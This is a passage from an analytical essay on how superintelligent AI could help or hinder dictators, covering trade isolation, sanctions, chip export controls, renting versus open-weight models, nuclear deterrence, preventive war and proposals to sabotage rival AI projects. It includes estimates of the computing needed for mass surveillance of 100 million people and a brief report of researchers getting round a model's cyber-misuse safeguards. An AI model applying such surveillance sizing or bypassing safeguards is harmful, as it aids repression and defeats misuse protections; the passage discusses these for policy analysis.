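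The spread of AI between countries also makes it more plausible that an authoritarian state could fall behind in AI and still lead in industrial growth, a possibility raised on Forethought's podcast. A state that copied a rival's AI a year late might gain more from it than the rival did if it used the copy in many more factories.

### What isolation costs

Economists usually measure the gains from trade by asking how much real income a country would lose if it stopped trading altogether. Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, found that several quite different models give the same formula:

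Loss = 1 − h^(1/e)

Here h is the share of a country's spending that goes on its own products, and e measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods when prices change. A common estimate of e is 5. In 2021, the year before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia spent roughly a fifth of its income on imports, so h was about 0.8. Russia's loss from ending all trade would be 1 − 0.8^0.2, or about 4.4% of income. For the United States, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare later estimated a loss of 2% to 8%, depending on the method.

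A dictator who would accept a 4.4% loss for independence may be underestimating the loss, because the basic formula treats all imports alike, as if a country could replace foreign chips as easily as foreign shoes. A version with separate products gives a loss of 1 − h^(s/e) for a product that takes a share s of total spending. Suppose that advanced chips take 1% of a ruler's spending, that he imports 95% of them, so h is 0.05, and that he can hardly replace them, so e is only 1. The loss is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or about 3%.

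Even this estimate is probably much too low for an automated economy. The formula assumes that people can make up for a shortage of chips by using more of other things. But if every robot needs a chip, a 95% fall in the supply of chips could eventually cut the production of new robots by about 95%, however little the chips cost. Trade statistics from ordinary economies are little help in estimating how severe this bottleneck would be.

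North Korea is the best-known example of long isolation. The Bank of Korea estimates that its income per person is about a thirtieth of South Korea's. After cheap Soviet oil and other aid stopped in the early 1990s, a famine killed several hundred thousand people or more. Bad planning caused much of this poverty, so isolation alone doesn't explain the gap. Yet the Kim family has ruled since 1948, keeping control at home while the population suffered terribly, and has built nuclear weapons that deter far richer countries. The country isn't fully isolated, though, and the Kims have needed China, which accounts for more than 90% of its recorded trade.

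Nazi Germany tried to use science to replace imports. The Allied blockade in the First World War had left Germans hungry, and in 1936 Hitler ordered a Four-Year Plan to prepare the economy for war and make it less dependent on foreign supplies. German chemists already knew how to make petrol from coal. It cost several times as much as imported petrol, and the plants used a lot of steel and coal that the army also wanted. By early 1944 the plants supplied most of the air force's fuel.

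But Germany still needed Swedish iron ore and Romanian oil, and it bought Soviet grain and oil until it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. In the memorandum that launched the plan, Hitler treated self-sufficiency as a stopgap until Germany could conquer more land. A superintelligence might find cheaper substitutes than his chemists did. If it couldn't, a ruler might again decide that taking a resource was easier than replacing it.

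Russia since 2022 is the largest recent test. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and banned sales of many chips and aircraft parts. Russia's output fell by between 1% and 2% in 2022, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, largely because of military spending. Some industries did much worse than the average. Car production fell by about two-thirds in 2022, and the country's largest carmaker sold new Ladas without airbags or anti-lock brakes because it could not get the parts.

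Russia later obtained many banned parts through traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere, often at much higher prices, and sold more of its oil to India and China. By 2023 China accounted for about a third of Russia's trade. Putin kept his office and his army kept fighting, but he now depends much more on the Chinese government. Russia never lost most of its trade, so its experience can't confirm the 4.4% estimate, but it does suggest that a few missing parts can hurt an industry far more than the national average indicates.

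### Do sanctions bring autocrats down?

Nikolay Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, found that economic pressure raised a leader's risk of losing office by about 28% on average. An increase of that size would raise the yearly risk for the fairly secure ruler in the earlier illustration from 6% to 7.7% and cut his expected tenure from 17 years to 13. But the study covered leaders of all kinds, so the figure may not hold for dictators. It may also overstate the effect if governments tend to put pressure on rulers who are already in trouble.

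In *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright studied authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997 and found that sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to fall, but had little effect on rulers backed by a dominant party or a military junta. They argue that personalist rulers rely more on foreign aid and taxes on trade to pay their supporters, while party and military regimes can raise other taxes and spend the money on repression or on buying people off.

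Sanctions can also help a ruler. *Claims to Legitimacy Count* (Julia Grauvogel and Christian von Soest, 2014) found that regimes with strong claims to legitimacy could use foreign pressure to rally support. *Better or Worse?* (Dursun Peksen, 2009) found that governments under sanctions tended to imprison, torture and kill more of their opponents. On this evidence, sanctions somewhat shorten the rule of some autocrats, lengthen that of others, and often make life worse for their subjects.

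A dictator with superintelligent AI might concentrate power in his own hands without becoming as vulnerable to lost revenue as other personalist rulers. In the earlier example of a ruler with $1 billion a year, machines that obeyed only him cut the cost of his supporters from $110 million to $1 million. Sanctions that halved his revenue would still leave him $500 million, so cutting his revenue would no longer threaten his coalition. His enemies would do better to withhold chips, spare parts or software. We can learn little from past studies about how well that would work, because no ruler has yet had a security service that would stop working without these supplies.

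### Who can withhold what

Companies in many countries help make advanced AI chips. Nvidia and other American companies design most of them, using software that comes mainly from a few Western firms. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips. It prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors for these machines. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the fast memory the chips need.

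The United States could not quickly learn to make chips entirely by itself. Davidson notes that it would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned. But American parts and designs are used throughout the supply chain, so the US government can forbid many sales that take place entirely abroad, and US allies control most of the other essential steps. The Dutch government, for example, has never allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to China.

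The knowledge may spread anyway. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers, had built a prototype machine that could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A superintelligence might shorten that timeline, but someone would still have to build machines that can polish the required mirrors to a precision of nearly an atom's width.

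China can also restrict supplies that other countries need. It mines roughly 70% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals with useful magnetic and optical properties, and refines about 90%. It also makes most of the strong magnets used in electric motors, including the motors in robots' joints. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some carmakers had stopped production lines because they had run short of magnets. In October, China announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States.

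This gives the Chinese leadership power over other countries that has little to do with AI, though robots would make it more valuable. That power may not last, because rare earths are not especially scarce in the ground, and other countries could build mines and refineries within several years if they accepted the pollution and higher cost. Copying an EUV machine is much harder. The ruler of a smaller country usually controls neither chips nor rare earths, so he has to stay on good terms with at least one government that does.

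Export controls also limit a ruler's power abroad more than his control at home. On the cautious assumptions used earlier, an AI that read the messages of 100 million people would need about 9,300 servers, or around 74,000 chips at eight per server. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, banned chips worth $1 billion entered China within a few months of 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be 33,000 chips, nearly half of what the system needs. A small dictatorship might struggle to smuggle that many, but it could use a smaller model or read only the messages of people it already suspects.

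Chips also keep working after an embargo starts. Suppose a ruler has as many chips as a rival state when sales stop, a tenth of his remaining chips wear out each year, and the rival doubles its stock every year. After five years he still has 59% of his chips, enough for a lot of police work. But he has less than a fiftieth of the rival's computing power, so he would probably fall far behind in designing weapons or training better models.

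### Cutting off rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips used to rent them in other countries' data centres. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, announced a rule against this. In its press release, BIS (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI in general, so the rule applies to chips that exist now.

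The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world uses advanced American chips to provide large amounts of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), those countries include Belarus, Iran and North Korea, and the rule also covers customers who train models on such a company's behalf. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 1% of what the surveillance system above would need. An owner can't avoid it by dividing the work among linked sites.

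National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can apply to chips that a foreign data centre installed long ago, if the owner starts using them for a restricted customer. So the American government can still restrict who uses a chip that a company in Malaysia already owns. For a dictator who rents computing power through friendly middlemen, this is a more serious problem than a ban on new sales.

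The Beijing company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap between releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Computing power inside China could not make up the difference. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027.

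To illustrate such a delay, suppose each release doubles a model's ability on some measure and American companies keep releasing every six months. A Chinese lab that started level with them but released only once a year would have models half as capable on that measure after one year, and a quarter as capable after two. This probably exaggerates the gap, because a lab that waits longer may make a bigger improvement each time. The forecast also comes from one unnamed person and describes a complete cut-off. But operators that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the government will judge each request separately.

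Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects Chinese models to fall further behind the best American ones at first, but thinks the US curbs could make China's industry harder to cut off later. Germany's synthetic petrol programme had a similar rationale, since a country that expects a blockade has reason to pay for an expensive substitute in advance.

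American policy has also changed direction more than once. According to Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 the government began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of refusing them by default. Neither a dictator who plans to rely on American hardware nor those who want to contain him can be sure what future American governments will allow.

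### What a ruler gains and risks by renting AI

A ruler without an AI industry can rent a finished model instead of computing power. He gets a better system than his own engineers could build and pays only for what he uses. But the model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can turn it off.

In June 2026, every customer of two leading AI models lost access to them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone.

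The government was concerned that people could get round Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this concern to a report that Amazon researchers had got the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could find the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Most users got Fable back the next day, after almost three weeks without it.

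Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could fall back on somewhat weaker ones. The greater worry for a foreign ruler is that he could lose the system that ran his ministries over a dispute that had nothing to do with him, in which an American company and the American government disagreed about a filter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) treats the possibility that the government might switch the models off again as a continuing risk to the company's plans to sell shares.

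The United Arab Emirates, whose ruling families plan to hand half of the federal government's operations to AI agents, has chosen to depend on American firms. A local company is building a data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, which is to operate it with Oracle. Its planned capacity is 1 gigawatt, about nine times what the surveillance system for 100 million people would need. The Emirates contribute money, land and energy, and get a major AI industry years before they could have built one alone.

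Renting AI run by foreign operators could also make a palace coup less likely. Gunitsky and Schneier compare a dictator's AI engineers to the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguards who overthrew several Roman emperors. But an American engineer in Abu Dhabi has no tribe or regiment for support, and no relative in the ruling family to put on the throne. Byzantine emperors hired Scandinavian bodyguards, the Varangians, for a similar reason. In 2011, The New York Times reported that Abu Dhabi had paid about $529 million for a battalion of foreign soldiers who could, among other things, put down revolts.

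But the Varangians had no government at home that could order them all to stop work at the same time. The operators in Abu Dhabi have to obey American law, and the chips reach the country only with American permission. If the ruler seized the building, he might find the models encrypted, and he would get no more updates or spare parts. His patron could also cut him off at the worst moment, such as during an uprising, or threaten to do so unless he changed his foreign policy. He would be trading some external power for more security against his own officers.

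A dictator who rents a foreign model also exposes his secrets to the company that runs it. Anthropic keeps customers' data on Fable for 30 days to catch misuse, so a security service that used the model to study dissidents would leave a month of evidence with a foreign company, which might then close the account.

Such dependence would grow as the systems improved. In Gultasli's interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warns that the United States might end up controlling nearly all of the most powerful AI. Access to superintelligence could then matter as much to a country's security as access to its most talented people does today. Most dictators would then depend on the United States for AI, and it could decide how much surveillance and weapons work that AI would do for them.

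The ruler also has some leverage over the supplier. A company that has spent billions in the Gulf loses money if it leaves, and the American government wants Emirati investment and military bases. If Chinese companies offer something nearly as good, the ruler can threaten to switch to them. He would have little bargaining power if only one country had superintelligence, and considerably more if two competed for his business.

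### Models that nobody can recall

A dictator could also use an open-weight model. Once he has downloaded it, he can run it on his own computers, and no company or government can switch it off. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in July 2026 that releasing such a model is irreversible and that its safeguards are easier to remove, according to The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. That month, the American company Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to contain a cyberattack because the safeguards on closed American models hindered its work.

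The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. This lag matters little for control at home, but a ruler who relied on a stored copy of an open-weight model would fall further behind every month in competition with a state that had better AI.

A dictator would still need chips to run a superintelligent AI. Mint reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 was painfully slow for users after its release in 2025 because the company lacked computing power. Moonshot released the model openly partly to get around this shortage, since companies elsewhere could run it on Nvidia chips that Moonshot could not buy. A dictator under embargo can download the model freely but may have too few chips to run it for a whole government.

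The supply of new open models also depends on foreigners. Chinese labs have trained some of their models partly through distillation, which uses a more capable model's answers to improve another model. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way from Anthropic's Fable, as Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports. Moonshot had attributed Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's design. But a person familiar with the company told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed its work and that it had turned to models from Google and Meta instead. If American companies get better at preventing distillation, the free models that a small dictatorship downloads from China will probably improve more slowly.

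China might also stop releasing its best models openly. The government was considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese models in response to American sanctions, though Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, thinks the government would need a strong reason to end open releases. Such limits would not affect copies that people already had. A ruler who expects a dispute with the United States or China could therefore rent the best model for his ministries and keep an open one in reserve for his police, with enough chips and spare parts to run it for several years.

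## Studies of war: whether an AI lead gives victory or safety

When embargoes fail, either foreign governments or the dictator can still start a war. A lead in AI might let him win wars he would lose today, but it might also give his rivals a reason to attack before he gains it. A ruler who loses a war badly can also lose office, although foreign intervention accounts for only a small share of dictators' forced exits since 1946.

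### The case for military dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that a state with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe how such a state might fight. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. A country with AGI could have tens of millions of scientists working on hypersonic missiles or directed-energy weapons, each as good as Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb. It could use the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to break into enemy computers. It could also field millions of drones that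 each flew as well as Erich Hartmann, the German pilot who shot down more aircraft than anyone else.

Autonomous forces might help a dictator more than a democracy, because dictators often weaken their armies out of fear of their own officers. Saddam Hussein kept tight control of his commanders for much of the Iran–Iraq War, and in February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula. He then gave able officers more freedom and let them rehearse large attacks, and in April 1988 they retook the peninsula in less than two days. With robots that could not plot against him, he could have had a competent army from the start.

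A dictator with robots would also not have to find soldiers. When Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. After that, he relied mainly on volunteers and paid them large signing bonuses.

### Why the better-armed side can lose

The conquistadors are a weaker example than they seem. Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 with roughly a thousand Spaniards, but tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought beside them, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders.

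More recent wars also show that better technology is not enough to win. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. The Soviet Union, which did not have to answer to voters, also gave up in Afghanistan. Most wars are limited, meaning that a state commits only part of its resources to an aim that isn't vital to it. The people it invades usually care more about the outcome and will endure more.

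Robots might change this. Governments tire of such wars largely because their soldiers die, so a ruler who lost only machines could keep an occupation going for as long as he could pay for it. But he would still need local people to run the country, or enough machines to do it without them, and either would cost money every year.

New weapons also have to exist in large numbers before an army can win with them, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Even if AI works out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly, somebody still has to build the factories, and the army has to make thousands of decisions about training, supply and command before it can use the swarms. AI could speed up many of those decisions.

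By the time one country's new weapons are ready, its enemy may have them too. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 with help from spies. A four-year lead would be long if AI were improving weapons every month, but AI would also help the enemy's spies.

### What software and factories did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best recent test of software in a large war, because both sides used drones and AI alongside artillery and infantry.

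Software made many weapons faster and more accurate. Ukrainian programmers built GIS Arta, which assigns each target to the gun best placed to hit it. Its makers say it cut the time between spotting a target and firing from about 20 minutes to about one. Other software lets a small attack drone steer itself over the last stretch of its flight, where jamming often cuts it off from its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that self-steering raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, 1,000 self-steering drones would hit about as many targets as 5,000 ordinary ones.

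Ukraine also made up for having almost no navy with cleverly designed sea drones and missiles, which drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in early 2025 that drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed on land.

But a state needs many drones before software can improve them. Ukraine made about two million in 2024, and depended on China for many of the motors, magnets and batteries. It also needed shells, which software cannot supply. In early 2024, NATO officials estimated that Russia was producing about 3 million a year, while the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million for Ukraine. Russian guns were firing around 10,000 shells a day and Ukrainian guns around 2,000. Better targeting could make up for only part of that difference.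 In February 2024 the Ukrainians had to give up the town of Avdiivka, partly because they had run short of shells.

Russia achieved this even though its economy is many times smaller than the combined economies of Ukraine's Western supporters. It had kept old ammunition plants that it could reopen, and it bought millions of shells from North Korea. In the first years of a war, then, existing weapons factories matter more than the size of the economy.

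Both armies also ran short of men. Drones made it deadly to move near the front, but soldiers still had to hold the trenches. Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in April 2024, and later that year more than 10,000 North Korean soldiers went to fight for Russia. Ground robots good enough to replace infantry would have helped either side a great deal, but neither had many.

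Neither side kept a new idea to itself for long. After each army learned to jam the other's drones, the Russians began to control some of theirs through long optical fibres, a cheap and rather old-fashioned method that no jammer can affect. The Ukrainians soon did the same.

This may not apply to superintelligence, since the two sides in Ukraine had similar technology and neither had AI that could design new weapons by itself. A fivefold gain from one piece of software is already large. If a superintelligence gave one side several gains of that size and the other side had none, the first side might win even with fewer factories.

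### Can AI find every nuclear weapon?

Even an AI lead big enough to win every battle may be of little use against a state with nuclear weapons, because such a state can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating the invading army. For this reason, Fearon considers the Kim regime in North Korea quite secure against invasion. He compares great-power wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions. Each side in a crisis bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a poor country that cares more about the prize can outbid a rich one.

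This works only if a state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined him in the 80,000 Hours interview, describe three ways to take this ability away. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

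Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, the ocean is full of noise, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the attacker would have to place huge numbers of sensors in the sea, some in waters that the enemy patrols. Missile launchers on trucks are easier to find, because AI is good at picking out a known shape from millions of images. But the defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

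An attacker also has to find every submarine and mobile launcher. Suppose a state has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99 to the power of 110, or about 33%. At 99.9% each, it rises to about 90%. A single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such an attack would be worth the risk:

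V = (I + (1 − q)·D) / q

V is the smallest prize that would justify the attack, q is the chance that the attack destroys all its targets, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With a 33% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth about 205, roughly twice the damage from retaliation. With a 90% chance, it would only have to be worth about 13. So AI could make a first strike much more tempting by raising its chance of success, even though the attacker would still risk retaliation.

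But the attacker would not know how likely he was to succeed. He could not rehearse the attack on real submarines, and a decoy that fooled his system once might fool it everywhere. Even if he killed the enemy's leaders, they might have left orders to retaliate. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles automatically. Goldstein and Salib expect more countries to copy Dead Hand if they come to fear AI, which would raise the risk of an accidental launch.

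Some strategists think an imperfect strike could still be useful, since losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A ruler who cared little about his subjects might accept losses that an elected leader would not. But the enemy would probably aim some of its surviving missiles at the ruler himself.

#### Could AI make missile defence cheap?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has survived because undermining it is too expensive, not because doing so is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence becomes cheaper than attack. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford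 tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, radar satellites to look for the wakes of submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

A tenfold cut seems difficult on his own figures. The two rocket-launch companies he looks at spend between 31% and 51% of their money on making and launching rockets, and most of the rest on research and administration. If AI did all of the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale replies that much of the price of parts comes from designing and testing them, and that a factory can spread those costs over many more units. That is a fair point, but it depends on having the large factory.

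Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is three and a half times the yearly output of the imaginary country of 100 million people used earlier. At a tenth of the price, the system would cost that country about 1.75% of its output a year. Its dictator could afford that, but it would protect him only against a small arsenal. His enemy could instead smuggle a bomb in by truck or boat, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 to attack its bombers.

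#### When speed matters more than cost

Most of these countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that countries generally need a very long time to change their strategic defences, and that if AI sped up science enough, the defender might be unable to keep up. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that very fast progress could leave one side vulnerable for short periods. Other countries can see a fleet of new satellites or a field of interceptors and respond to it, but they might not notice that a rival had become much better at analysing the pictures it already had.

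The sceptics seem right that a disarming strike will remain a terrible gamble as long as the defender has some warning and some money. They are less convincing about a superintelligence that improves greatly within months, because their argument depends on the defender having time to respond.

Nuclear weapons deter some attacks but not others. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed that the United States would risk its own cities to prevent it. But Russia did not attack any NATO country, which Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, takes as evidence that deterrence still works. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if nuclear arsenals survive, the country leading in AI could win proxy wars and wars against smaller countries but could not rule the world.

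Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a dictator with a large AI lead might be able to bully most of his neighbours, except those with a nuclear-armed ally who would fight for them. A dictator with nuclear weapons but no AI lead would be fairly safe from invasion by a democracy that has the lead.

### Why a rival might attack first

Fearon's best-known article, *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asks why states fight when both would be better off with a deal. War is destructive, so the two sides could agree beforehand on whatever division of the prize a war would produce and avoid the damage. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning it, and war does 0.1 of damage to each side. Each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so any deal that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than a war.

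One reason states may still fight is that they cannot trust each other to keep a deal after the balance of power changes. Suppose a dictator expects an AI lead that would cut his rival's chance of winning a war from 50% to 10%.

| | Rival's chance of winning | What the rival expects from war | What the dictator expects from war | Most the dictator would concede to avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
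| Now | 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After the AI lead | 10% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Once the dictator has his lead, he can expect 0.8 from a war, so he will never give the rival more than 0.2. He may give it nothing, since it would gain nothing by fighting. The rival can expect 0.4 by fighting today, so it attacks. Each side then expects 0.4, although peace would have left 0.2 more for them to share. The dictator could promise to give his rival 0.4 forever, but nothing would make him keep the promise once he had the lead.

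In this model, the rival attacks if its chance of winning is going to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the chance falls by 0.4 and the combined losses are 0.2. If each side's losses would exceed 0.2, as they certainly would in a nuclear war, the rival does better to wait. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) similarly notes that the declining state holds back only if its own losses from fighting would be high enough. The dictator's nuclear weapons could therefore protect his AI programme while it was growing.

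The dictator could also keep the peace by giving up a lot before the lead arrives. Suppose the prize yields a benefit every year, and the rival values each year's share 10% less than the previous year's. If the dictator gave the rival the whole prize for nearly three years and a 0.2 share after that, the rival would value this as much as going to war. He has time to do this if his lead is five years away but not if it is six months away, so a sudden lead is more dangerous to him than a gradual one.

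The rival's beliefs matter as much as the truth. Suppose the rival is unsure whether the lead will ever arrive, and the dictator always concedes as much as he can, which is 0.6 without the lead and 0.2 with it. The rival then does best to attack if it thinks the lead is more likely than not to arrive. The dictator's boasts about his AI might make his neighbours more obedient, but they could also lead a nervous one to attack by convincing it that the lead is likely.

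Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or limit what its AI systems can do. They think reassurance would be hard if an American lead were certain, because the gains from breaking a promise could be far larger than any embarrassment. It would be easier if other countries had real doubts about whether the lead would come or what the United States would do with it.

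A dictator would find it even harder to reassure others. No court or legislature can hold him to his word, and the more officials he has replaced with AI, the fewer people could refuse to carry out an attack he had promised not to make. Patell and Guest also point out that a government's aims can change once it has overwhelming power. This is a particular worry with a single ruler when nobody knows who will succeed him.

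#### How often states attack rising rivals

States have sometimes attacked a rival's weapons programme before it produced a weapon. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb, and in the early 1960s it considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided not to. According to Winter-Levy, the United States held back after 1945 partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate such a strike and did not want to start another war.

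Researchers therefore disagree widely about how likely such an attack is in the case of AI. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. The historical cases suggest that a dictator without nuclear weapons has more reason to worry than one who has them. A dictator falling behind in AI might also be the attacker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that weaker states losing ground may be tempted to automate their decisions about nuclear weapons.

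### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use this danger to restrain states. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to get sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to get far ahead.

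Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that great powers can credibly threaten to attack each other's AI sites. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each side would also struggle to decide when to attack, because AI improves in many small steps and each would have to guess the other's progress. Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by leaving neither side anything to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first at any time.

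Cyberattacks could avoid the need to bomb hundreds of sites, but they may not work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds the condition that governments would have to be able to spot some level of progress and stop it before anyone built AI smarter than people.

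In their reply in AI Frontiers, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that the moment to watch for is when AI does all AI research without human help, because this is the most likely way for one state to pull far ahead. They also say that promises can't replace threats, since Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get a decisive lead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart.

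Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a clearer threshold than "dangerous AI", but spies would find it hard to detect from outside, because a laboratory where AI does 95% of the research looks much like one where AI does all of it.

Most of this debate is about the United States and China, and the objection about hundreds of targets hardly applies to a smaller dictatorship. A ruler with one or two large data centres is in about the same position as Saddam Hussein with his one reactor. He could bury his computers or spread them over many sites, but this would cost more, and a suspicious neighbour would see it as preparation for war.

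The ruler's rivals would have little reason to bomb a system that only watched his own people, but they might be unable to tell that this was all it did. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, thinks that signs visible from outside will probably not reveal whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. The surveillance system described earlier, with its 9,300 servers, is perhaps too small to frighten anyone. A much larger centre built to run the ruler's ministries might frighten his rivals, even if he had no plans to act abroad.

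*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive a rival's advances instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr also prefers resilience over making threats. If a democracy's power grid and armed forces could withstand an AI-assisted attack, a dictator's lead would be worth less to him, and the democracy would have less reason to strike before he got it.

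### Would the ruler know when he could win?

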